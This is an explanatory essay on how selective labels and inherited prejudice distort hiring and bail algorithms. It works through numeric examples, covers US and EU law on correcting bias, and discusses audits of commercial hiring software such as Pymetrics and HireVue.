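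Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the college can't always ignore letters it knows to be biased, because decision-makers often have nothing better to go on. A mortgage lender, for example, can hardly assess risk without income, assets or repayment history. Kleinberg and colleagues also think a program is much better than a person at working out which information means different things for different groups.

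Their argument is convincing if the grades are fair and the students in the data are typical of the applicants. Selective labels make the argument harder to apply. B's students might outperform their letters because teachers underrated them, or because a prejudiced admissions officer admitted only the B applicants who were most impressive in interviews. The college's records could look the same either way. Raising B's scores corrects an error in the first case but creates one in the second, because new applicants from B will not be as strong as those the officer let in. If the grades themselves are prejudiced, showing the program each student's group helps it learn that prejudice.

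The case for using group data to test a program is stronger. A firm can't find out whether a group-blind model treats A and B differently unless it knows who belongs to each. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull needed defendants' race to measure discrimination in their bail algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues note that investigators can test how a program's decision would have changed if some feature of the applicant had been different, but can't meaningfully do this with a human decision-maker. They want the law to require firms to keep the training data and other components so that investigators can run such tests.

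### What US law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also prohibits some practices with a disparate impact, meaning they disadvantage one of these groups even if nobody intended it. To win a disparate-impact case, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer can therefore be sued for leaving a disparity alone or for the way it corrects it.

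A 1991 amendment bears most directly on separate cut-offs. Its text, as quoted on the legal-information site Mondaq, bars employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", or using different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. According to the law review article *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), the amendment ended "race-norming", the practice of adjusting aptitude scores by race. The article also cites *Dean v. City of Shreveport*, a 2006 case in which a federal appeals court held that separating civil service exam scores by race and sex amounted to using different cut-offs. The provision doesn't specify whether a score that a program computes from a résumé is an "employment related test". If it is, the equal-opportunity correction with a separate cut-off for each group is illegal in hiring.

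Using group membership as an input is risky even if the score isn't a test. In the running example, members of group A lose jobs because the program gives their group 0.7 and group B 0.8. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally, so a rejected applicant from group A could sue for disparate treatment on the same terms as one from group B.

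The law is less settled when a firm uses group data to design a program that then applies the same rule to everyone. The law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that scholars too often assume such work discriminates against white people and then try to justify it as affirmative action, when they should first ask whether each step is discrimination at all. For instance, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that medical costs were a poor measure of need by comparing Black and white patients. A hospital could respond by predicting chronic conditions instead, without giving its program anyone's race.

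The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view and considers even a neutral rule intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On this view, a firm that changed its label because the old one measured performance badly would be in a stronger position than one that made the same change to hire more people from B.

*Don't Let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) argues that some methods of accounting for bias remain lawful, including banding, in which an employer treats candidates as tied when their scores are too close to separate reliably. If 0.70 and 0.73 were within the margin of error, for example, the firm would not rank one above the other, but it would still have to choose within the band. A lottery would treat everyone alike, while choosing members of B first would raise the legal problem again.

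The Supreme Court permitted some voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have undermined these cases. It says that, at a minimum, race-based decisions are permissible only to remedy specific instances of past discrimination. The firm in the example would struggle to show such instances from its files, because a prejudiced manager and a fair one could have left the same records.

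Federal policy has moved against disparate-impact claims since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. McGuireWoods explains in *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) that the order seeks to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed such liability from its rules for organizations that receive federal funding, which include many universities.

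The Office of Legal Counsel followed with its opinion on June 9, 2026. It argued that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. It also declared unlawful the 1979 affirmative action guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Those guidelines had allowed employers to consider race or sex when responding to an actual or potential disparity, without first establishing that anyone had broken the law. The EEOC rescinded them effective July 6. Employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

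None of this has changed Title VII. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. Lawsuits over hiring software, such as *Mobley v. Workday*, can therefore continue without the federal government's support. Employers now face less risk from federal regulators if they leave a disparity alone, but more if they correct it by treating groups differently.

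Keeping group data to test a program is safer. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to rules that push employers into constant racial analysis, but it accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

### What EU law allows

In the European Union, a firm may have trouble holding data on group membership. Data-protection law places special restrictions on sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health, though not on sex or age. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally made an exception for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. They could process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

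The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. The exception is therefore available to an employer that buys hiring software as well as to the company that wrote it. The regulation's preamble calls the detection and correction of bias a "substantial public interest". Article 4a mentions in particular systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, a description that fits a hiring program retrained on the people it chose.

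An organization may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it meets six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must not be enough to correct the bias. The organization must limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, which replace people's names. It must control and document who has access, and it may not pass the data to others. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why it needed the data.

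Article 4a allows this work but doesn't require it. Separate provisions of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to look for and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 regulation delayed those duties for hiring software and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

The conditions suit some corrections better than others. A firm could use data on ethnicity to discover that its label was unfair, train a new program that doesn't use ethnicity, and then delete the data. A program with a separate cut-off for each ethnic group would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the firm used it, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. Article 4a covers only the processing of the data. Equality law governs whether an employer may then hold applicants from different groups to different cut-offs.

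## Correcting for selection with data already collected

A firm that suspects its old manager of prejudice may not want to run a lottery and wait years for the results. It already has the manager's decisions on all 800 applicants and the performance of the 300 people hired. What it can learn from these records depends on what it assumes about the 500 applicants it didn't hire.

The success rate of all the applicants in a group is

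share hired × success rate of those hired + share rejected × success rate the rejected would have had.

The manager hired half of A, and 70% of them did well, so the first part is 0.35 for A. The second part could be anything from 0, if none of the rejected applicants would have done well, to 0.5, if all of them would have. A's true rate therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.85. For B, the first part is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20, and the second is between 0 and 0.75, so B's true rate lies between 0.20 and 0.95. Both ranges contain the right answer, 0.5.

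The width of each range is the share of the group that the manager rejected. B's range is 50% wider than A's, and if τ were 0.4, the manager would hire nobody from B and B's range would run from 0 to 1. Prejudice removes information about the group it targets, and more applications to the same manager would not restore it.

The lower ends of the ranges, 0.35 and 0.20, are the scores that the "accepted and successful" label produced. A firm that uses this label assumes that every rejected applicant would have failed. This lowers both groups' scores, but it lowers B's more because the manager rejected more of B.

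### Reweighting past hires

If the manager selected only on recorded features, the rejected applicants would have done as well as hires with the same features. The firm can then use those hires to stand in for them, as Li and colleagues did with interviewed applicants. It weights each hire by one divided by the chance that the manager would hire someone from that group with those features.

Kallus and Zhou use these weights to check whether a program is fair to everyone it will judge. By their Proposition 6, the share of a group's qualified applicants whom the program accepts is

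total weight of the successful hires it would accept ÷ total weight of all successful hires.

Suppose the firm had recorded each applicant's chance of performing well, and the manager decided one case in five by coin toss. The records for B would look like this.

| Chance of performing well | Hired from B | Performed well | Weight of each hire | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
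| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 72 | 1.11 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 84 | – | 200 |

Without weights, B's success rate is 84 out of 120, or 0.70. With weights, it is 200 out of 400, the correct 0.5. A program that accepts everyone with a chance of success of at least 0.6 would accept 95% of the successful hires from A and 93% of those from B, which looks slightly unfair to B. With weights, both figures are 70%, so the firm would learn that its single cut-off is already fair.

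Without the coin tosses, reweighting would fail, because nobody hired from B could represent the applicants whose chance of doing well was below 0.7. Very small chances of acceptance also make the estimate unreliable. The ten B hires with a 0.2 chance of doing well represent 100 applicants, so if three happened to do well instead of two, the estimated number of qualified applicants would rise by ten. In their stop-and-frisk study, Kallus and Zhou capped the weights at 10. A cap limits the influence of any one record but leaves part of the distortion uncorrected.

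Reweighting also fails if the manager used unrecorded information. In the original example, where the résumés are identical, every hire from B gets a weight of 4, so the weighted success rate is still 0.8. Weights change how much each kind of file counts, but not the success rate among people with the same file.

A firm that kept its rejected applications can estimate the weights from them. Police have no record of the people they did not stop, so they need a separate sample of the population, such as the census survey that Kallus and Zhou used.

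Unrecorded information can even reverse a program's ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examined three models that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained the models on patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test, to predict who would have a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery. Among such patients, the models scored someone who had the procedure above someone who did not 74–77% of the time. For patients whom doctors had not tested, the researchers instead checked the scores against major heart events in the next 30 days, an imperfect sign of missed disease. The models scored someone who had such an event above someone who did not 38–48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

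Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and doctors seldom order an invasive test for a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them. Suppose a hidden disease affects 10% of patients with normal ECGs, and doctors test 90% of those who have it but only 5% of those who don't. Two-thirds of the tested patients with normal ECGs then have the disease, compared with about 1% of the untested. A model trained only on the tested patients' ECGs may learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease. Weighting those patients by their ECGs would not correct this, because two-thirds of the weighted group with normal ECGs would still have the disease.

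### Comparing strict and lenient managers

If the firm has several managers who differ in strictness, it can allow for unrecorded information without knowing what it was. Suppose the firm randomly assigns 400 applicants from B to each of three managers.

| Manager | Share of B hired | Success rate of those hired |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25% | 0.8 |
| Middle | 50% | 0.7 |
| Lenient | 75% | 0.6 |

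Each extra 25 percentage points in the hiring rate lowers the success rate by 0.1. If this linear trend continues, a manager who hired everyone would see a success rate of 0.5, the true rate for B.

The managers need not be fair. These three could all have an ordinary bar of 0.5, with prejudice penalties of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. A firm with a single prejudiced manager can't observe most of B's applicants, but a firm whose managers differ in prejudice can use those differences to learn what B's applicants are like.

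The assignment of applicants to managers has to be close to random. If the lenient manager worked at a branch that attracted weaker applicants, the hires there would do worse for that reason as well, and the line would fall too steeply.

The last part of the line is also a guess, because none of the three managers hired anyone from the weakest quarter of B. If those applicants had no chance of doing well, instead of a chance of 0.2, the records would be the same but the true rate would be 0.45.

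Differences in managers' skill at choosing can cause a larger error. If the lenient manager hired 75% of B at random, those hires would succeed at B's overall rate of 0.5. A straight line fitted to success rates of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 gives about 0.37 at full acceptance, when the true rate is 0.5. The line is wrong because the true relationship bends, since skill at choosing makes no difference when everyone is hired.

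### Testing a program against judges

Researchers can also use differences in leniency to compare a program with human decision-makers without estimating missing outcomes. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction. Researchers start with the people whom the most lenient decision-maker accepted. The program ranks them and rejects the least promising until its acceptance rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker. Everyone left has a known outcome, so the researchers can compare the program's results with the stricter decision-maker's.

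In the example, the lenient manager hired 300 of 400 applicants from B. To match the strict manager's 100 hires, the program must choose 100 of those 300. It has only their résumés, which are identical, so it chooses at random, and about 60 of its choices do well. Of the strict manager's hires, 80 did well, so interviewing added about 20 good employees. The firm could not have discovered this from the program's predictions, because a program trained on the strict manager's records would predict a success rate of 0.8 for everyone in B and seem just as good as the manager.

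Contraction can't test a program at a higher acceptance rate than the most lenient manager's, and the result is imprecise if that manager handled few cases. It also gives the program no credit for recognizing good applicants whom even that manager turned away.

Bail is well suited to such comparisons because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. Kleinberg and colleagues used this randomness, along with other methods, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Their simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% while jailing the same share of defendants, or reduce the jail population by up to 42.0% without increasing crime. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and so did the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

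The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges were responding to "noise" as if it were useful information. An algorithm that ignores the noise can do better than the judges, even though they know more about each defendant. But these figures describe what would happen if the algorithm's choices were final. Courts usually give judges risk scores as advice, which they can overrule.

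### Removing discrimination from bail scores

Arnold and colleagues used differences between judges to build a new algorithm as well as to evaluate an old one. Their data covered 567,687 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, handled by 265 judges. The outcome was misconduct, meaning a defendant missed a court date or was rearrested before the case ended. A defendant's misconduct potential is whether either would happen if a judge released them, which is unknown for defendants who stayed in jail.

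The researchers say that an algorithm discriminates if it gives Black defendants higher risk scores, on average, than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. They measure this with the equation

risk score = α + Δ × G + φ × Y* + error,

where G is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one, and Y* is 1 for a defendant who would commit misconduct and 0 for one who would not. Δ is the average gap between Black and white defendants with the same Y*. The definition resembles equalized odds but applies to scores instead of decisions. If the groups differ in average score only because they differ in misconduct potential, Δ is zero.

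Most risk scores used in bail are linear, which means that the algorithm multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The gap then splits into one piece for each input:

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γ_Kβ_K.

Here β is an input's weight, and Γ is the gap in that input between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. An input adds to discrimination only if the algorithm gives it some weight and it differs between equally risky Black and white defendants.

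The same calculation works for hiring. Suppose the firm's program adds 0.1 to an applicant's score for an internship, and that among applicants who would perform equally well, 60% of A and 40% of B have done one. Γ is then −0.2 for B and β is 0.1, so counting internships lowers B's average score by 0.02 compared with equally good applicants from A.

To remove the gap, the researchers purge each input before training the algorithm:

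purged input = original input − Γ × G.

In the hiring example, this adds 0.2 to the internship value of everyone in B. An applicant from B with an internship now has a value of 1.2 and one without has 0.2, while A's values stay at 1 and 0. Equally good applicants from the two groups now have the same average on this input. Once the firm purges every input this way, any linear program it trains on them has a Δ of zero.

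A more common adjustment removes the whole difference between groups in each input, including any part that reflects a real difference in outcomes. Unless the groups have the same average outcome, this adjustment generally leaves some of what the researchers define as discrimination.

Arnold and colleagues tried two other corrections. One keeps the original inputs but chooses weights that make the pieces of Δ cancel out. The other subtracts Δ from the disadvantaged group's scores, and also works for nonlinear programs. Purging and subtraction both require knowing a person's race when the program scores them, so an employer that used either one could face a claim of disparate treatment.

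Calculating Γ requires averages that involve the missing outcomes, such as the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct and the share who both have a felony conviction and would commit misconduct. The researchers calculated these averages for the defendants each judge released, then extrapolated to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. New York's courts rotate judges through shifts, so among defendants in the same courtroom and time period, the assignment of judges is largely random. A test found no clear sign that defendants' characteristics predicted their judge's leniency.

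All 12 inputs differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly all raised Black defendants' scores. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants who posed the same risk. A conventional algorithm, trained only on released defendants, scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Purging eliminated this gap, and the new algorithm's average squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional one's.

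Arnold and colleagues call this combination a rare "free lunch". But the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, and purging reduced that gain slightly. A court that had already corrected for selection would have to accept less accurate scores to make them fairer, though the loss in New York was very small. The gap is exactly zero because of how the researchers built the algorithm, and that result is only as reliable as the extrapolated averages.

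### How far to trust the extrapolation

No judge in New York released everyone, so the researchers could not check their estimates directly. Instead, they repeated the analysis with other extrapolation methods. The table gives the estimated gap, in percentage points, between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

| Method of extrapolation | Conventional algorithm | Algorithm corrected for selection but not purged |
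|---|---|---|
| Flexible line (main method) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Straight line | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Quadratic curve | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Separate estimates for each court | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Separate estimates, allowing judges to change over time | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Switching the extrapolation from a straight line to a curve hardly changes the gap for the conventional algorithm, so the evidence that it discriminated is fairly solid. The same switch doubles the gap for the corrected algorithm. The conventional algorithm's weights come directly from released defendants, so only the input gaps depend on the extrapolation, whereas the corrected algorithm's weights depend on it too.

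Another assumption, which none of these alternatives tests, is that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. New York judges can also set money bail. If strict judges set higher bail, and defendants with more money at stake behaved better, part of the difference between judges' results would come from the bail rather than from whom they released. The researchers cite earlier studies that support the assumption.

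New York is a good place to extrapolate because some judges there released at least 85% of defendants. Employers, by contrast, often accept only a small fraction of applicants. Suppose applicants' chances of performing well follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and three managers judge those chances perfectly.

| Managers' acceptance rates | Success rates of those hired | Straight-line estimate for all applicants |
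|---|---|---|
| 70%, 80% and 90% | 0.550, 0.535 and 0.519 | 0.50 |
| 5%, 10% and 15% | 0.706, 0.675 and 0.655 | 0.22 |

The lenient managers' records give the right answer, but the strict managers' records give a figure less than half as large. As managers accept more people, the success rate falls quickly at first, when they are choosing among a few exceptional people, and then levels off. The strict managers' records cover only the steep part. Because prejudice lowers B's acceptance rates, the firm would usually have to extrapolate further for B than for A and could make a larger mistake about B.

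A court with one judge can't extrapolate, but it can still purge the inputs using data on released defendants alone. In New York, where judges released most defendants, this left an estimated gap of only 0.2 points.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

The firm can report a range instead of relying on a line. With the three managers, random assignment alone narrows the range for B considerably. The lenient manager hired 75% of B, and 0.6 of those hired succeeded, so B's true success rate is at least 0.45. The quarter not hired could add at most 0.25, so the upper limit is 0.70.

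With one manager, the firm can use a sensitivity analysis, which shows how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a conclusion. Reweighting treats the rejected applicants as no worse than people hired with the same résumé. If their success rate would have been lower by δ, the estimates become 0.7 − 0.5δ for A and 0.8 − 0.75δ for B.

| How much worse the rejected are (δ) | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
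|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

B's applicants come out ahead only if δ is below 0.4. The true value is 0.4 in both groups, but the firm can't learn that from its records. It can use them to identify the question it has to argue about, which is how well the manager's interviews separated good applicants from bad ones. The table also uses the same δ for A and B, which would be wrong if the manager interviewed one group more carefully.

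*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, by Ashesh Rambachan, Amanda Coston and Edward Kennedy, presents a general framework for bounding a program's performance under different assumptions about the selection process.

That paper examines whether an employer or a court could replace its current program with one that is more accurate and no less fair, a question that matters in discrimination law. An accurate program rarely accepts people who would fail or rejects people who would succeed, and a fair one accepts similar shares of each group. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of results that no other program can improve on in one respect without doing worse in the other.

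The researchers make no assumption about how people got into the records. They fill in each missing outcome as if the current program were right, counting a person as a success if the program would accept them and as a failure if it would reject them. A rival program is then wrong about every such person it would treat differently. If the rival still makes fewer mistakes, it would beat the current program by at least as much with any other set of missing outcomes. The researchers prove that if the current program is off the frontier under every possible set of outcomes, a single rule improves on it under all of them. This rule makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the gap in acceptance, and does not take group membership as an input.

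For example, suppose the current program accepts everyone with a certain résumé. In the past, 100 people with that résumé applied. The manager hired 80, and only 20 of those did well. Even if all 20 rejected applicants would have done well, accepting everyone means 60 mistakes, while rejecting everyone means 40. If the firm cares only about the number of mistakes, it can be sure that its program is too generous to this kind of applicant.

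It is much harder to show that a program is too harsh. Suppose the firm's program rejects everyone from B. The records contain 80 successes, but if the applicants the manager rejected would all have failed, rejecting everyone from B means 80 mistakes and accepting everyone means 320. Even if all 100 of the manager's hires from B had done well, the firm could not prove the program too harsh. To prove it without further assumptions, the firm would need recorded successes from more than half of all B applicants. If prejudice led the manager to hire half of them or fewer, the firm cannot prove by this standard that excluding B was a mistake.

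The method also requires both recorded successes and failures for every kind of file, which rules out applicants whom past managers never accepted. It treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious. The work is theoretical so far, and software and applications are in development.

### Detecting prejudice from outcomes

The firm might also use performance records to check whether the manager was prejudiced. B's hires did better than A's, at a rate of 0.8 against 0.7, which suggests that B faced a higher bar. That is correct here, but average outcomes are an unreliable guide. In the earlier variation where B's applicants were slightly weaker, the prejudiced manager would look fair and an unprejudiced one would seem to favour B.

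Averages mislead because they include people far above the bar, whom the manager would have hired anyway. A difference between two bars is clearest among people who only just cleared them. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) explains what researchers can conclude from comparing these marginal cases, the people whom the decision-maker was indifferent about accepting.

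Under the decision rule used throughout, a marginal applicant's expected performance is exactly c in group A and c + τ in group B. If the manager's expectations are accurate, 70% of the people with an expected performance of 0.7 will do well. The marginal success rates therefore equal the bars, and

marginal success rate for B − marginal success rate for A = (c + τ) − c = τ.

Hull proves that a manager with accurate expectations and different bars will always fail this test, and that a manager who fails it can't be engaging only in accurate statistical discrimination. But failing does not prove dislike, because a manager who had mistaken beliefs about B or was pursuing some goal other than performance could also fail.

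A further check can sometimes distinguish between these explanations. If a manager ranks applicants accurately, each additional batch of hires should do worse than the one before. Hull combines this check with the marginal test.

| As the manager hires more people | Marginal outcomes equal | Marginal outcomes unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Each batch does worse than the last | Accurate statistical discrimination | Taste-based discrimination |
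| Some batches do as well as the last, or better | Biased beliefs | Biased beliefs |

These labels describe only the manager's behavior, so a manager who underrates B can end up in the same cell as one who dislikes B. Hull's term "biased beliefs" also covers a manager who accurately predicts something other than performance.

To find the marginal cases, a researcher would ideally tell a manager to hire slightly more people from a random selection of applicants and see how the extra hires perform. Without an experiment, researchers can compare managers by dividing the increase in successes by the increase in hires. In the example, the middle manager hired 100 more people from B than the strict manager did and had 60 more successes, so the marginal success rate was 0.6. Between the middle manager and the lenient one, it was 0.4. The rate should fall like this if the managers rank applicants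 accurately.

This comparison works only if the managers rank applicants in roughly the same order. Suppose a fourth manager hired half of B at random. Of those 200 hires, 100 would do well, 20 more than the strict manager's 80. The apparent marginal success rate would be 0.2, even though this manager's hires had an average chance of doing well of 0.5. Hull notes that bail judges seem to differ in skill. Researchers can allow for this only by making further assumptions about how judges' information and skill vary.

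A manager can also pass the test and still treat a group worse. Hull describes a study by Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller of state troopers in Texas, who searched minority drivers more often than white drivers. The marginal searches showed no sign of bias. Among drivers who looked alike in the records, the typical trooper seemed to search roughly at random, but searched more of the minority drivers. This made the marginal search no different from the average one, and the test could not detect the extra burden on minority drivers. The second check could, because random searches succeed at the same rate however many a trooper makes.

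Conversely, a manager who hires equally qualified people from both groups at the same rate may fail the marginal test, because equal rates generally require different bars when the groups differ. A firm may therefore have to choose between passing the test and satisfying equal opportunity.

Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy doubt that the test reveals prejudice without strong assumptions. Suppose a manager sets a bar of 0.5 for applicants who live nearby and 0.7 for those who live far away, regardless of group, and most of B lives far away. B's marginal hires will do better than A's, but Canay and colleagues would not call the manager biased, because applicants from the same place face the same bar. Hull would, because accurate predictions of performance can't explain the decisions. He adds that their definition requires a researcher to specify everything the manager took into account,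 which is often impossible. They disagree about what counts as bias, but a firm that finds unequal marginal outcomes still has to look for reasons such as distance before it accuses anyone of disliking a group.

Marginal outcomes can also help correct the program. If the three managers rank B's applicants accurately and in the same order, the quarter whom even the lenient manager rejected should do no better than the last batch hired, whose success rate was 0.4. That quarter can then add at most 0.1 to B's true success rate, so that rate must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

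## What hiring systems in use predict, and what audits show

The firm in the running example knows what it trained its program to predict. Many employers instead buy hiring software whose vendor has chosen the label. That choice determines which of the earlier results could apply, and vendors' documents describe several labels.

### Human judgements as the label

Dayforce sells personnel software that grades job applicants. According to Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025), the software learns from each customer's past recruiting. It treats candidates whom recruiters moved forward as positive examples and those they declined before an interview as negative ones. It typically starts learning once a job has 20 of each. The software also checks how closely an application matches the job description and compares the candidate's experience with that of past candidates.

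The label here is the recruiter's decision, so we should expect bias inheritance. To guard against bias, Dayforce says it removes names from applications and learns from all past candidates, not only those hired. Removing names helps only if nothing else in the application reveals the candidate's group. Learning from all candidates avoids selective labels, since recruiters made a decision about each one, but the software still learns the recruiters' judgement.

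Recruiters can see the software's grades while making the decisions it will learn from next. In Cowgill's study, recruiters agreed with a program more often when they knew what it had chosen, so recruiters who see the grades could confirm early mistakes in the new training data.

To build the models that score recorded job interviews, HireVue had trained analysts rate several thousand answers, then trained a model for each skill on their ratings. HireVue's *The science behind AI scored* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' scores and human ratings, above the 0.60 it gives as the recommended standard. The employer's recruiters didn't supply the ratings, so the ratings don't carry their prejudices, but they do carry any prejudice the analysts share. Close agreement with the analysts can't rule out such prejudice, since the program at St George's agreed even more closely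 with its selection panel and reproduced the panel's prejudice.

Workday's Spotlight, which came from the company HiredScore, is harder to classify. It grades applicants from A to D on how well they match a job's requirements. Workday's *Responsible AI with HiredScore* says the algorithms learn from positive and negative examples of "considered candidates", in balanced percentages for each group. A positive example could be someone a recruiter moved forward, someone the employer hired or someone who did the job well, and the theorems have different implications for each. Race and gender are not used in the grades themselves. Workday's *Responsible AI at HiredScore* says the company uses them only to balance the training data and test the results.

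Balancing removes only some inherited prejudice. Suppose half of the 400 applicants from B belong to an association for B professionals. The manager hires 10% of its members and 40% of the other B applicants, 100 people in all. To balance the data, a vendor keeps these 100 hires and a random 100 of the 300 rejected applicants. Half of B's examples are now positive, the same share as A's. But only 25% of the association members' examples are positive, against 67% for the rest of B, so the program still learns to mark members down. Workday says that HiredScore also ignores hobbies and university names and removes features correlated with demographic data, which should catch some signs like association membership.

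None of these vendors clearly trains its software on how well the people hired later performed. HireVue comes closest, since it says it compares candidates with "top performers" in the same position, but it trained on the analysts' ratings. Another vendor, Eightfold, calls its score a "predicted degree of match" between a job and a candidate, which doesn't specify an outcome. Eightfold's *Unlocking retention* notes that people usually assume, without demonstrating it, that recruiters' résumé decisions are linked to job performance, and it examines whether Eightfold's score is related to employee turnover. That check is useful, but it doesn't mean the score was trained on turnover. Even the programs in Cowgill's experiment and *Hiring as Exploration* predicted job offers or hires rather than performance on the job. Bias reversal in hiring depends on a label for later performance, which these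 products don't clearly use.

### Resemblance to current employees

Pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. To build a model for a job, it used game results from at least 50 people already doing that job as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model then scored applicants on how much their play resembled the employees'.

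Suppose the firm in the running example built such a model from the manager's 300 hires and 300 random applicants, and the inputs revealed each person's group. Group A would have 200 employees and 150 random applicants in the data, so its score would be 200/350, or 0.57. Group B would have 100 employees and 150 random applicants, for a score of 0.40. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, which here means everyone from A and no one from B. With an unprejudiced manager, both groups would have scored 0.5. Using only the 220 employees who performed well would barely help, giving scores of 0.56 and 0.42, because a group's score would still depend on how many of its members were hired, and prejudice lowers B's share of the hires.

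Real game results are a much weaker indicator of race than this. A model trained on them would inherit prejudice from past hiring decisions only if racial groups played differently on average, in ways that also distinguished the employees from other people.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses Pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers looked for adverse impact, which they defined using guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A position has adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

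| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.32% | 10.62% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% |
| Additional applications recommended if those positions had treated the groups equally | 29,320 | 11,513 |

The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people. Across all positions, the rate for Black applicants was 90% of the white rate, which passes the four-fifths test, as an earlier analysis by Pymetrics also found. The problem appears only when each position is examined separately. Pooling can hide even extreme differences. If one job accepted 80% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, and another job of the same size accepted 40% from A and 80% from B, the combined rates would be equal. Bommasani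 and colleagues note that New York City's guidance for its law on hiring algorithms appears to let auditors pool data from many employers in this way.

The 25.87% figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, but the models still recommended many of those applicants. It covers only people who reported their race, about 40% of the total, and positions with at least 30 such applicants. The researchers expect the true extent of adverse impact to be greater.

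The models produced racial gaps, but the records don't show why. The employees used to train a model may have been unrepresentative because the employer was prejudiced, or because few Black people lived in the town. A model trained on as few as 50 employees could also have picked up chance patterns in how they played. Or the racial groups might have differed in something that mattered for the job. Bommasani and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted success.

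Pymetrics also tried to remove adverse impact from its models before employers used them. Gaps appeared anyway, as one would expect if the people it tested the models on differed from those who later applied, a problem Kallus and Zhou describe. The study did not test this explanation. One could test whether models inherit employers' prejudice by comparing models for similar jobs at employers known to have been more and less prejudiced.

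### The same people rejected everywhere

When many firms use the same vendor, an applicant may be rejected by all of them for the same reason, whereas a prejudiced manager can turn an applicant away from one firm. Among people who applied to ten positions through the vendor Pymetrics, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. Overall, the models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications. If the ten recommendations were independent and each had that rejection rate, about two applicants in 10,000 would be rejected from all ten.

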